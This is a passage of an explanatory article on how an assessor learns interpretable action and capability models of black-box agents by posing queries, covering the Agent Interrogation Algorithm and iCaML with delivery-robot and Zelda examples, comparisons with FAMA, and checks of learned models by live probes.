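**Query 3.** Starting from the working state, the assessor moves the truck to l2. The robot can no longer load, so loading requires the truck to be at the location. This leaves 50 models.

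Next, the assessor puts the truck back and moves the package to l2. This is the same as Query 1, which the robot failed, so the assessor reuses the stored answer. Only the package's position differs from the working state, so the assessor can now attribute the failure to it. The package must be at the location too, and 20 models remain.

**Query 4.** The last change makes in(p1, t1) true in the working state, so the package is both at l1 and in the truck. The robot still completes the step, so the precondition doesn't depend on whether the package is in the truck. This leaves 12 models.

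Three effect slots are left. The working state gives a distinguishing query for each, and the assessor already has the answers from Query 2. The truck was still at l1 after loading, which rules out an effect that removes it. The package was no longer at l1 and was in the truck, so loading makes at(?p, ?l) false and in(?p, ?t) true.

| Start, in terms of p1, t1 and l1 | Robot's answer | What the assessor settles | Models left |
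|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any query) | | | 343 |
| 1. Truck at l1, package elsewhere | 0 steps | Nothing yet | 343 |
| 2. Truck and package at l1 | 1 step; package in truck, truck at l1 | Three precondition settings ruled out | 125 |
| 3. Truck elsewhere, package at l1 | 0 steps | Precondition: truck at location | 50 |
| 1 again (stored) | 0 steps | Precondition: package at location | 20 |
| 4. Truck and package at l1, package also in truck | 1 step; package in truck, truck at l1 | Precondition: "in" absent | 12 |
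| 2 again (stored) | Truck still at l1 | Effect: truck's location absent | 6 |
| 2 again (stored) | Package not at l1 | Effect: package not at location | 3 |
| 2 again (stored) | Package in truck | Effect: package in truck | 1 |

The remaining model is the one given at the start. The robot carried out only four queries, but the assessor used their answers eight times.

If the simulator rejected the starting state of Query 4, the assessor would be left with two functionally equivalent models, one of which also requires that the package not already be in the truck.

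### Why the most informative next step can be the wrong one

Query 2 is much more useful than the other three. If the assessor used the whole answer at once, including the effects, this query alone would cut the 343 models to 12. It seems sensible for an assessor to next ask the query it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Researchers call this maximising expected information gain, and it is a common way to choose experiments.

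The Agent Interrogation Algorithm takes any plan that separates the two versions it is comparing, even if another plan would also settle several other slots. Verma and colleagues explain that the usual methods of choosing a query would have to consider every possible plan, and there are too many. A robot with 20 possible instructions has 8,000 plans of three steps and 3.2 million of five.

The assessor could reduce the work by scoring one instruction at a time and always choosing the best. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, show that such a short-sighted strategy can fail badly when several steps are needed to reach a state where the agent would reveal something. They study automated science, in which a program chooses experiments. Some actions, such as building a microscope, produce no information themselves but make later measurements possible.

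Their proof uses a very simple problem in which a program has to find out whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. The program can always run a test that uses few resources and is right slightly more than half the time. It can also complete a chain of preparatory steps that reveal nothing about the hidden value but make an exact test available. The program looks d steps ahead and ranks its options by how much information they would produce within those steps, relative to the resources they use. The chain has d + 1 preparatory steps, so the exact test is always just beyond the steps the program considers.

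This program rates the first preparatory step the same as a wasted action. It chooses the quick test instead, because that test gives at least a little information. The situation is the same afterward, so the program chooses the quick test again and never gets close enough to the exact test to detect its value.

The amount of work depends on how accurate the weak test is. If it is right 51% of the time and the program must reach 95% confidence, the program will need more than 3,000 tests on average, according to the formula in Hassoon and Dredze's proof. Two preparatory steps that each take three times as much work as a test, followed by the exact test, would take as much work as 7 tests. The ratio between these amounts grows without limit as the weak test's accuracy approaches 50%.

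Hassoon and Dredze also ran simulations in which a program had to identify part of a hidden logic circuit. Observing the outside of the circuit used little of the program's 30-unit budget but revealed very little about that part. To measure the part directly, the program first had to build two tools, which used 3 units each. A program that always chose the action with the highest information gain per unit never built a tool and solved none of 100 circuits. Their planner, CG-Plan, solved all 100 using an average of 9.2 units. When they made the outside of the circuit more revealing, the simple program also worked and used no more units than CG-Plan.

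Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. In tests, a program that looked H steps ahead succeeded exactly when it needed fewer than H tools, and for any fixed H there are problems with a longer chain. Exhaustive search also grows quickly. With 11 available actions, it examined 135 possibilities per decision when looking two steps ahead and 18,661 when looking four steps ahead. Random exploration was also unreliable. A program that acted at random 10% of the time failed in every trial when the observations that used little of the budget were weak enough, even with ten times the usual budget. Randomly simulating future steps worked, but it needed more simulations as the chain got longer, and it relied on knowing what each tool made possible.

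CG-Plan avoids the trap by estimating the total cost of reaching an answer, which is the cost of the missing tools plus the cost of the measurements still needed afterwards. The planner never built anything when the estimate left out the cost of tools, and when it left out the cost of later measurements, the planner built the right tools but then wasted its budget on uninformative measurements.

The same problem could come up with a delivery robot. Suppose the robot can unload a truck only after unlocking the cargo door, and the key is at a depot. Once the assessor knows how the robot drives, picks up keys and opens doors, it has nothing more to learn from those steps. An assessor that scored one instruction at a time would therefore have no reason to send the robot to the depot. A deterministic robot always gives the same answer, so instead of repeating a weak test thousands of times, the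 assessor would probably run out of informative instructions and stop before it had learned how unloading works. Hassoon and Dredze describe a similar outcome for a version of their problem in which the cheap test can never give enough confidence.

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm can handle this in two ways. If it has a saved state in which the door is already unlocked, it can start the query there. Otherwise, the planner can include the trip to the depot in the query. The planner looks for a difference at the end of the plan, so the earlier steps don't need to be informative.

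However, the planner can only include the trip if the candidate models already describe what driving, picking up the key and unlocking the door do. CG-Plan relies on similar knowledge, given to it in advance, of what every step requires and makes possible. Hassoon and Dredze say that learning this from experience is a major prerequisite for using their planner outside constructed test problems. Learning it is the assessor's whole task, so early in an assessment, when the assessor has learned few effects, it has to rely mostly on the saved states.

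Srivastava and Verma describe a different approach in GLIB, another system that learns by acting. GLIB picks a goal it has not tried before, plans a route using its current, still incorrect model, and learns from what happens. If it can't find a plan after several tries, it takes a random action. This is guaranteed to reveal every transition the system can reach only in the limit of unlimited exploration.

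Hassoon and Dredze designed their problems to make short-sighted strategies fail, and they say they haven't shown how common such problems are in real science. It is also unclear how common they are for robots. If a few dozen random states of a warehouse include open and closed doors, and trucks with and without packages, the assessor may never need a long plan. But if the door is locked in every saved state and the planner can't find a way to open it, the assessor has no query that would separate the remaining versions of the unload instruction. It then keeps them all, just as it would if they were functionally equivalent.

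## Checking that the learned model is correct

An assessor that has settled every slot has a complete model, but the user still needs a reason to believe it. Verma and colleagues offer a proof that the Agent Interrogation Algorithm ends with the correct model, and experiments on agents whose true models they already had. The proof relies on an assumption about the saved starting states that often fails in a simulator. The owner of a real robot has no true model to compare with, so they can check the finished model only by testing its predictions.

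### What the three theorems prove

The assessor searches for queries by turning two versions of a model into a planning problem. In their first theorem, Verma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution exactly when some query distinguishes the versions.

The planner reaches its goal only when the versions disagree, so any plan it finds, together with the starting state, is a distinguishing query. Conversely, if a distinguishing query exists, its plan takes the planner to the goal from that query's starting state.

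This second half helps only if the planner has the right starting state. The planner tries only the saved states, so when it finds no plan, there may still be a distinguishing query starting from an unsaved state.

The second theorem is that the assessor discards only wrong versions in queries where the agent completes the whole plan. If a version predicted a failure, or a final state that conflicts with the agent's, no way of filling in its remaining slots would give the agent's true model.

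The proof is by induction on the slots. The empty model is a safe starting point because it contains no claims. Suppose the current model is correct for the slots filled so far, and the assessor tries out one more. The candidate versions differ only in that slot, so their predictions are the same and match the agent's behaviour until the last action. If a version's prediction is wrong at that last step, the error must come from the new slot.

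The second theorem doesn't apply to failures, although the assessor needs them to confirm a precondition.

The third theorem is that the algorithm always stops and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's. If the agent completes a plan, the assessor discards only wrong versions. If the agent fails, the assessor works out the precondition of the failed action. Either way, it settles at least one slot, and the number of slots is finite.

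The weak point is the part about failures. Verma and colleagues state that the assessor infers the correct precondition, but they don't prove it, and their description of the procedure seems to contain the mistake discussed in the previous section. That mistake is easy to fix, but the assumption about starting states is a bigger problem.

### When no saved state lets an action run

After a failure, the assessor searches the saved states for one where the failed action works. Verma and colleagues don't say what it should do if there isn't one.

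Suppose the delivery robot has an instruction charge_truck, which works only at the depot, and no saved state has a truck at the depot. The assessor tries charge_truck somewhere else and it fails. The search for a working state finds nothing, so the failure settles no slots, and if the assessor repeats the query, it gets the same stored answer. The proof that the algorithm terminates requires every round to settle at least one slot, so it no longer holds.

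A programmer could make the assessor stop at this point and return what it has, but the slots of charge_truck would still be undecided. If the program prints undecided slots as absent, the user will read that the robot can charge a truck anywhere and that charging changes nothing. Both statements are false, so the model is not functionally equivalent to the robot.

Some methods that learn from recordings avoid this error by being cautious. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) describes a learner whose model allows an action only where the recordings show that it works. With no recordings, the model contains no actions. Such a model can leave out much of what the agent can do, but it never includes something the agent can't do. An assessor could similarly list charge_truck as an instruction that it has never seen succeed.

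Marpally explains why the experiments mostly avoided the problem. For agents that run directly on a planning model, the assessor can create a state in which every statement is true, instead of searching the pool for a working state. Each package is then at every location and in every truck at once. Any action that only needs statements to be true will run in this state. The assessor then removes statements one by one to see which ones the action needs.

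A simulator would reject such a state. The trick also fails for an action that requires something to be *false*, as some do in Termes, one of the test domains. The third theorem is therefore well supported for agents that accept any combination of statements, but less well supported for simulated robots, which are the ones users care about. For each instruction, a user can at least check that the assessor's log contains one success and, for every precondition in the model, a failure in which only that precondition was unmet.

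### Ten planning domains and two picture games

Verma and colleagues tested the assessor on ten domains from the International Planning Competition. In each, the agent was a program that followed the domain's published model, which they hid from the assessor. They ran the assessor on ten problems per domain and averaged the results. They also ran it five times on each of the two games with pictures, Sokoban and Doors.

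Verma and colleagues count the slots in the table as twice the number of predicate combinations times the number of actions.

| Domain | Predicate combinations | Actions | Slots | Queries | Queries per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 | 0.49 |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 | 0.44 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 0.31 |
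| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 | 0.44 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 | 0.25 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 | 0.13 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 0.27 |
| Sokoban (pictures) | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 | 0.96 |
| Doors (pictures) | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 | 6.30 |

Verma and colleagues report that the assessor learned the correct models. For the ten competition domains, it used far fewer queries than slots. Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, has 7¹⁵ (about 4.7 trillion) possible models, and the assessor found the right one in 17 queries. Most domains took between 5 and 25 milliseconds per query. Freecell, a card game, took 2.24 seconds per query and about 20 minutes in total.

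These experiments test the algorithm, but not whether real agents fit the kind of model it learns. The ten competition agents were themselves models of this kind, and the two games run on PDDL models displayed as pictures. In all twelve cases, the user's vocabulary could express a perfectly correct model, which isn't guaranteed for a household robot.

### Why did Doors need 252 queries?

Verma and colleagues write that in practice they never needed as many queries as there are slots. But Doors took more than six queries per slot, which contradicts this. Even comparing each pair of the three versions once for every slot would take only 120 queries. Neither Verma and colleagues nor Marpally explains why Doors took so many.

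The other picture game, Sokoban, also needed more queries per slot than any of the ten competition domains. Unlike those domains, the two games have simulators that reject invalid states, which could add queries. A grid has statements about every cell, so when the assessor changes them one at a time after a failure, the simulator may reject many of the resulting states, wasting those queries. The assessor can also end up with two versions of the model that no valid state can distinguish. It must then keep both and compare options for the next slot within each. Two surviving versions would double the maximum from 120 comparisons to 240, and four would raise it to 480.

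The smaller pool of starting states may have made this worse, but it can't explain why Doors was so much harder than Sokoban, whose pool was the same size. Whatever the reason, someone planning to assess a simulated robot shouldn't base their budget on the competition domains.

Recording why the assessor poses each query would be an easy way to find out more. The code is public in AAIR-lab's *Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA)* repository, which includes the planners and the stored states, although the lab warns that most of the code is undocumented. A limited search found no group outside Arizona State that has reproduced the main results, though one may exist. For now, the query counts and the comparison described next come from a single laboratory.

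### The comparison with FAMA

*Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (2021) notes that most methods for learning action models at the time worked offline from recordings of executed plans. Verma and colleagues compared their assessor with one of these methods, FAMA.

FAMA also uses a planner, but to learn the model from recordings. Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia (2019), in *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning*, had shown how to turn learning from examples into a planning problem. In FAMA's version, some of the planner's moves insert a statement into an action's precondition or effect. The planner looks for a set of insertions that lets the learned actions reproduce the recordings.

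According to *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024), FAMA can learn from recordings with gaps, even if only the first and last state of each are available. This is useful to a company with years of warehouse logs and no simulator. But FAMA doesn't guarantee that the agent can carry out an action in every state where the learned model allows it.

To compare the two methods, Verma and colleagues gave FAMA random recordings of three actions each, adding more until it ran out of memory. They measured accuracy as the share of slots in the true model that the learned model got right. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner than the assessor, but its accuracy then fell and rose again as more recordings arrived, so there was no clear point at which to stop adding them. The assessor's accuracy converged, and the assessor took less time per query.

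Verma and colleagues attribute the oscillation to recordings that don't cover everything an action can do. If the package is in the same city as the depot in every recording so far, FAMA may add that as a false precondition. A later recording may lead FAMA to remove it or to add a different false one.

FAMA did worse in other domains for different reasons. It ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman and produced a faulty planning problem for Logistics. It couldn't learn Termes correctly because it assumes that preconditions never require a statement to be false.

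The comparison may be unfair to FAMA, because the assessor chose its data and FAMA got random data. Three random actions in a warehouse may only move a truck back and forth. People who use FAMA can give it better data. In *Towards Action Model Learning for Player Modeling*, Krishnan, Williams and Martens (2021) used a planner to solve two game levels, and FAMA learned two action models from the solutions.

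Verma and colleagues chose random recordings because their method is meant to generate useful ones automatically. They set the length at three steps because the assessor's longest plans had three. This reasoning is fair if the question is whether an assessor should pose its own queries or make do with whatever it happens to see, but the comparison doesn't show which program learns more from the same data. They could have tested this by giving FAMA the assessor's queries and answers, at least in the domains FAMA can handle.

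### Blue crates

A coincidence in the recordings can look like a rule, as with the brown packages in the first section. Verma and Srivastava give the example of a robot that has only ever delivered blue crates. It seems to need blue crates until an assessor gives it a red one and it delivers that too.

Some methods try to repair such errors by removing every condition that no action can change. They assume, for example, that a crate's colour doesn't matter if the robot can't paint crates. Verma and Srivastava point out that this doesn't work if the robot has an instruction for painting. These methods can also remove conditions that the model needs. A delivery truck can't change which towns have a road between them, but it still needs the road.

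Recordings can also leave out real conditions. If a truck has only driven within one city, a learner can't tell from the recordings whether a drive has to start and end in the same city.

Verma and Srivastava conclude that models learned only from observation may be neither sound nor complete, and they cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that passive data, however plentiful, can show associations but not causes. This is a little too strong in the fully observable, deterministic case, because the next state there depends only on the current state and the action. A recording of the robot delivering a red crate therefore gives the same information as a query that makes it deliver one. The advantage of a query is that the assessor can have the robot deliver a red crate whenever it needs that example, instead of waiting for one to occur.

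The difference is greater when the recorded states leave out something relevant. Suppose they don't include whether a truck's cargo door is locked, and human operators only tell the robot to load the truck after they have seen that the door is unlocked. Loading will succeed in every recording, so no number of recordings will reveal that the door matters. An assessor that poses its own queries would at least run into failures it couldn't explain.

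### Two kinds of intervention

In the theory of causation, an intervention is a change an experimenter makes to one part of a system to see what else changes. Verma and Srivastava describe the assessor's queries as two kinds of intervention.

In the first kind, the assessor learns preconditions by setting the starting state. For example, it moves the package away from l1 and tries the loading again. In the second kind, the assessor learns effects by choosing the robot's action. For example, it has the robot load the package, instead of waiting for the robot to do so, and compares the states before and after.

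They arrange these parts in a diagram that they call a dynamic causal decision network. For load_truck at time t, it has four parts:

- the state at time t, with the positions of the truck and the package;
- the decision whether to carry out load_truck at time t;
- a true-or-false variable for whether load_truck can run;
- the state at time t + 1.

An arrow runs from the state at time t to the variable for whether load_truck can run, and the statements in the state that determine this variable are the action's preconditions. Arrows also run from that variable and from the decision to the next state, and the statements that change as a result are the action's effects. If the assessor chooses load_truck when it can't run, the state stays the same.

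To decide what counts as a cause, Verma and Srivastava use a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Take the claim that the package's being at l1 is a cause of load_truck being able to run. The definition has three conditions:

1. Both things are true: the package is at l1 and the robot can load it.
2. If the assessor changes the package's position and holds the relevant other facts fixed, the robot can no longer load it.
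3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The package is at l1 and is blue" fails here, because the position alone is enough.

The crate's colour on its own fails the second condition, since the robot delivers the crate whatever its colour.

The second condition requires the assessor to change only one thing, which is called a hard intervention. This is often impossible in a simulator. A package that leaves l1 has to go somewhere, so when at(p1, l1) becomes false, at(p1, l2) or in(p1, t1) becomes true. An intervention that also changes other things is called soft. If load_truck(p1, t1, l1) fails after the assessor moves the package to l2, the assessor can't tell from the failure alone whether the package has to be at l1 or must not be at l2. It can ignore the second explanation only because the action's preconditions may not refer to anything except p1, t1 and l1.

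If the package goes into the truck instead, this solution isn't available. The assessor may be left with the two models from the load_truck example, which are functionally equivalent but imply different causal relationships.

This undermines Verma and Srivastava's theorem that the learned model has exactly the same causal relationships as the agent's true model. They cite the 2021 result to show that the two models have identical slots, but Verma and colleagues had proved only that the models are functionally equivalent. The theorem still holds when a single model remains at the end, provided that the rest of the proof is correct. When several remain, the user can rely on the predictions they share, but some of the listed preconditions may not be causes.

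### Does choosing the questions help by itself?

A more recent experiment separates two ways that asking questions might help a learner: the questions may produce better data, or the act of choosing them may itself help. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o work out hidden functions from their inputs and outputs. Some were short programs that turn a list of numbers into another value. Others were rules for which strings of letters are allowed, such as some number of As followed by equally many Bs. The rest were economic equations describing which of two baskets of goods someone would prefer.

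When GPT-4o received up to 100 random examples, it stopped improving after about 10, while a statistical method designed for each task kept improving. But GPT-4o continued to improve on all three tasks when it received 10 random examples and then chose up to 50 queries of its own.

Geng and colleagues then ran the control that was missing from the comparison with FAMA. They gave a second run of GPT-4o the queries and answers from the first as ready-made examples. The second run had the same data but did worse on all three tasks. The statistical method didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either. So part of the improvement came from choosing queries to test a hypothesis, rather than from better data.

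This result supports active querying, but it doesn't automatically apply to the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, tended to invent overly complicated rules or overlook some of the examples, and testing its own ideas helped with both. The assessor applies the same elimination rule to every answer, so it has neither problem. Any advantage its queries have over random ones must come from the data they produce.

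### Testing the finished model on new queries

Researchers can compare the learned model with the true one, slot by slot, when they use a test domain. For a real robot, the best available check is to have the learned model predict the outcomes of new queries, then pose those queries to the robot and compare the results with the predictions.

Marpally faced this problem with four video games that had no true model. For each recording from which he had extracted the games' actions, he checked whether the learned model allowed a plan from the first state to every later one. It always did. This test is weak because the model was built from the same recordings. It also only detects things that the model wrongly forbids, so a model with the right effects and no preconditions would pass.

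Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding test, which they call a world-model probe, in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*. They train an agent to play Atari-style games and test the agent's own readable model of how the game works, but the test would work just as well for a model of a robot. They save the state of the game, run a short sequence of actions from there in the real game, and have the model predict the result of the same sequence from the same state. Then they compare the prediction with the real result.

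They build the sequences in four ways. The last column adapts each to the delivery robot.

| Sequence | How Shindo and colleagues build it | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observed replay | Repeat part of a recording | Repeat a delivery from the log |
| Local counterfactual | Change one or a few actions near a failure or reward | Same delivery, but drive off before loading |
| Policy branch | Let the agent continue as it normally would | Give the instructions that the user would give on an ordinary day |
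| Mixed branch | Start with a recorded part, then change the rest | Begin a logged delivery, then send the truck elsewhere |

Over five runs per game, the evaluation used 1,280 stretches of recorded play and 142 to 150 live probes. On the recorded stretches, the model correctly predicted 58% to 72% of the details that changed, depending on the game. On live probes with altered actions, it scored 0.61, 0.55 and 0.38 in the three games. The two measures differ slightly, but the lower scores on live probes suggest that a model can fit the records better than it predicts new situations. A decision tree, a simple statistical model trained on the same data, scored 0.21 or less on the live probes.

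Shindo and colleagues count only the details that change during a probe. This matters for robots too. Describing where things are in a small warehouse with 3 trucks, 10 packages and 5 locations takes 95 true-or-false statements, and loading one package changes two of them. A model that always predicts no change would get 93 of the 95 right, or 98%. The assessor should score only the statements that changed or that the model predicted would change, along with the number of completed steps.

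For a robot, a check of this kind could go as follows:

1. Make new starting states, preferably by a different method from the one that filled the pool. If random walks produced the old states, use edited states or another warehouse layout.
2. Choose sequences of all four types, some of them longer than the three steps that the assessor used for learning.
3. Include sequences that the model predicts will fail. If the robot completes one anyway, the model has a precondition too many. A failure where the model predicted success usually means that one is missing.
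4. Save the predictions before running anything, and turn off the store of earlier answers.
5. If a probe exposes an error and the assessor repairs the model, use fresh probes for the next check.

Longer sequences can expose mistakes that were unlikely to show up during learning. Suppose the truck has room for only two packages, and it isn't full in any saved state. Every query about load_truck may then involve a truck with space left, in which case the assessor will learn a model with no capacity limit. A probe that loads three packages in a row would reveal the missing limit, because the third load fails.

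For a deterministic agent, one wrong prediction shows that something is wrong with the model, the simulator or the tests for the predicates. If 150 random, independent probes all succeed, the user can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on fewer than 2% of probes like these. This bound doesn't apply to situations that the probes never include. For example, if every new starting state still has a blue crate in it, a model that wrongly requires one will pass all 150 probes.

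## Finding capabilities larger than single actions

The assessor described so far learns about the instructions on the developer's list. That works for a delivery robot with an instruction called load_truck, but many agents have much smaller actions. Verma and colleagues' paper on capabilities, published at the KR conference in 2022, uses a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to get a key, defeat a monster called Ganon and leave through a door. The program that plays the game has five actions, the keys W, A, S, D and E. The first four turn or move Link, and E does everything else.

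An assessor could learn a perfect model of these keystrokes and still know almost nothing about whether the program can fetch the key. In that model, W would move Link up if he is facing up and the cell above is free, leave him in place if the cell is blocked, and turn him to face up if he was facing another way.

More detail about the keys wouldn't show what the program can achieve, because that also depends on how it chooses which keys to press. A program that plans its route and one that presses keys at random have the same five actions, so they would get the same model. An update to the planning software could also change what the program can achieve without changing what any key does. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actions from its capabilities, which are the results it can bring about with its own planning or learning algorithms. They list six capabilities for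 the Zelda program: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door.

Verma and colleagues start with the user's words and look for the skills. In earlier work, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez started with a given set of skills and had a program invent symbols to describe them, which a person would then have to interpret.

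### From recordings to candidate capabilities

The user's vocabulary for the Zelda game has seven predicates. They cover where things are, which cells are walls or clear, whether Link has the key, whether he is next to something, whether Ganon is alive, and whether Link has escaped. The vocabulary is coarser than the pixel colours the program works with and, as in Marpally's version of the game, has no predicate for the direction Link is facing.

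The assessor's algorithm, Interactive Capability Model Learning (iCaML), uses this coarseness to decide where one capability ends and the next begins:

1. Give the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and record every state it passes through.
2. Translate the recorded states into the user's vocabulary. If several states in a row look the same, keep only one.
3. Treat each remaining change from one state to the next as a candidate capability.
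4. Replace the particular objects with parameters, and merge candidates that then have the same preconditions and effects.
5. Use queries to complete and correct the preconditions and effects.

Verma and colleagues showed a short example in their conference talk. Link is standing next to Ganon, and the program presses S, A, E, A. The first two keys only turn Link, E kills Ganon, and the last A moves Link into the cell where Ganon was. The user has words for only the last two changes, so the assessor gets two candidate capabilities, one for defeating Ganon and one for moving.

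In the third step, the assessor records the candidate's effects, which are the statements that became true or false. The state before the change also narrows down the preconditions. If Ganon was alive when the capability worked, the capability can't require him to be dead.

In the fourth step, the assessor puts the statements in a fixed order and numbers the objects in the order they appear. A candidate might start with Ganon alive, Link in cell 6, Ganon in cell 5, and Link next to Ganon. Ganon becomes object 1, Link object 2, cell 6 object 3 and cell 5 object 4. If Link kills Ganon somewhere else in another recording, the cells differ but the numbered pattern is the same, so the assessor merges the two candidates.

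The descriptions are still incomplete. If a capability makes a statement true that was already true in the recording, the recording doesn't show that effect. A statement that was true every time also isn't necessarily a precondition, as with the brown packages.

### Asking an agent that finds its own way

The assessor completes the descriptions slot by slot, using the Agent Interrogation Algorithm to find distinguishing queries. A query is now a starting state and a sequence of capabilities, such as "go next to the door, then open the door". The agent can't carry out this sequence because it doesn't recognize these capabilities. The assessor can't translate them into keystrokes either, since opening the door requires different keys depending on where Link stands and which way he faces.

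So the assessor instead asks the agent to reach particular states. It uses the current descriptions to work out the state that each capability in the sequence should lead to, called a waypoint. Each waypoint is a list of statements in the user's vocabulary, so the assessor picks a full simulator state that fits it. Then it sends the agent state reachability queries, in order, to check whether the agent can get from each waypoint to the next. The agent tries each step in the simulator with its own planning method, and the assessor stops at the first "no".

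Together, the answers take the same form as the response to a plan outcome query, which gives the number of completed steps and the last state reached. In the talk's example, the assessor wants to know what happens if Link goes to the door and tries to open it without the key. The agent answers "yes" for going to the door and "no" for opening it, so it completed one of the two steps.

A "yes" now means that the agent has *some* route to the requested state, and that route may include other capabilities. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether Link must be next to Ganon to defeat him. It puts Link across the room and asks whether the agent can reach a state in which Ganon is dead and Link is back in his original cell. An agent that can search for any route could walk over, kill Ganon and walk back. It would answer "yes", and the assessor would drop the requirement.

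Verma and colleagues don't discuss such detours, and their published description requires Link to be next to Ganon. An agent with a fixed routine that never walks back would produce this result. The broader description would be true of the searching agent, which can defeat Ganon from across the room. But "precondition" would then mean what the agent needs before it sets out, while for load_truck it meant what must hold at the moment of loading.

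### Opening the door, from keystrokes to description

Verma and colleagues print a full description of only one capability, defeating Ganon. The following example for the door is constructed from the game's rules and vocabulary, assuming that the door opens only once Ganon is dead and that opening it ends the game without moving Link.

Link has the key, Ganon is dead, and the door is at cell_9_2. The recording contains three keystrokes:

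| Key | In the simulator | In the user's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Link at cell_7_2, facing down | Link at cell_7_2 |
| D | Link turns right | No change |
| D | Link moves to cell_8_2 | Link at cell_8_2, next to the door |
| E | The door opens and the game ends | Link has escaped |

The assessor drops the repeated state and gets two candidates. The first is moving next to the door. The second begins when Link is next to the door and holding the key, and Ganon is dead. Its only visible effect is that Link has escaped.

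Srivastava and Verma explain that the assessor takes a capability's first parameters from the statements that changed, then uses queries to find any others. The statement "Link has escaped" mentions only Link, so the door and the monster become parameters only if the queries show that they matter. The assessor tests this with three queries. In each, it changes one circumstance of the successful recording and asks the agent to reach the same state, with Link escaped.

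- **No key.** Link is next to the door, Ganon is dead, and the key is lying in its cell. The agent answers "no". It could fetch the key first, but then the key would no longer be in its cell, and the final state would not be the one requested.
- **Ganon alive.** Link is next to the door with the key, and Ganon is alive in a far corner. The agent answers "no" again, because killing Ganon would also lead to a different final state.
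- **Not next to the door.** Link has the key and Ganon is dead, but Link is at cell_4_2, and the requested state has him still there. The agent could walk to the door and open it, but the game would then be over and Link couldn't walk back. The answer is "no".

The finished description is:

```
(:capability open_door
  :parameters (?door ?monster)
  :precondition (and (has_key)
                     (next_to ?door)
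                     (not (alive ?monster)))
  :effect (escaped))
```

The assessor would give the capability a neutral label such as c6, and a person would choose a name like "open door" after reading the description. A template turns the description into a sentence: if the player has the key and is next to the door, and the monster is defeated, the player can act to escape. The sentence doesn't include which buttons to press or where the door is, but a reader would learn from it that having the key isn't enough.

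### What the guarantees require

Verma and colleagues assume that the game is deterministic and fully observable and that the agent doesn't change. They also need two conditions that didn't matter for single instructions.

One condition, which they call local connectivity, is Marpally's assumption that the agent can get from any simulator state to any other with the same description. This lets the assessor pick any simulator state that fits a waypoint. The other condition is that the vocabulary can express a correct deterministic model of the capabilities. If it lacks a word that a capability depends on, the agent's answers can contradict each other.

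Under these conditions, Verma and colleagues claim four results:

- The model is *consistent*: it has a capability for every change in the recordings.
- It is *maximally consistent*: adding another precondition or effect would conflict with something that an agent behind these recordings might do.
- It is *realizable*: wherever a capability's precondition holds, some sequence of primitive actions leads to the predicted result.
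- With enough random recordings, the probability that the assessor finds every capability the vocabulary can express approaches 1, as long as each of them has some chance of appearing.

The proofs of the first two use the theorem that the Agent Interrogation Algorithm discards only wrong versions. As the previous section explained, that theorem covers only queries that the agent completes, so the results for capabilities have the same gap.

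Realizability is the guarantee that matters most to a user, but it requires only that a suitable sequence of keystrokes exists, not that the agent would find it. This makes no difference if the agent searches every possibility. For an agent with a fixed routine, though, it brings back the problem with the keystroke model, because the agent can't do something for the user if it would never choose the necessary keystrokes.

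The fourth result depends on the recordings. In the experiments, each recording came from the agent's solution to one randomly generated game. If the goal in that game is only to get the key, and Link never fights Ganon, the assessor has no candidate for defeating Ganon and never queries the agent about it. The finished model won't include the capability, and its user can't tell whether the agent is unable to defeat Ganon or just didn't do so in the recording.

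### Two kinds of agent in four games

Verma and colleagues tested iCaML on four grid games from the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of simple arcade-style games for AI research:

| Game | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Zelda | Defeat Ganon, get the key and leave through the door |
| Cook-Me-Pasta | Cook pasta and tuna separately and combine them, unlocking a room if an ingredient is inside |
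| Escape | Push blocks into holes to clear a path to the cheese |
| Snowman | Carry three pieces to the goal one at a time and stack them in order |

The games were randomly generated on grids of various sizes, with obstacles filling 20% of the cells in every game except Escape. The assessor can also take a list of the properties a user cares about, so it doesn't have to describe everything the agent can do.

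One type of agent, the search agent, answered each query with A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. The other type, the policy agent, followed rules the researchers wrote by hand. The method is meant for learned policies too, but these experiments didn't include any.

In all four games, both types of agent needed more queries as the grid got bigger. The policy agents needed more queries than the search agents in almost every case, but they answered each one faster. They only had to follow their rules, while the search agents explored the whole space of possible states each time.

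The policy agents needed more queries because they failed many of them. The requested waypoints often weren't on the path the agents would take by following their rules. For example, an agent might always fetch the key before going after Ganon. It would then fail if the assessor asked for a state in which Ganon is dead and the key is still in its cell, even though the game allows that state. The assessor could then list holding the key as a precondition for defeating Ganon. The game has no such rule, but the precondition correctly describes this agent, which is what the user wants to know about.

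These experiments measured how much work the assessment takes, but couldn't measure the models' accuracy because nobody has a true list of these agents' capabilities to compare them with. Marpally's test on four video games checked the models against the recordings they came from, which is weak evidence of their accuracy, as explained in the previous section.

### Do the descriptions help people?

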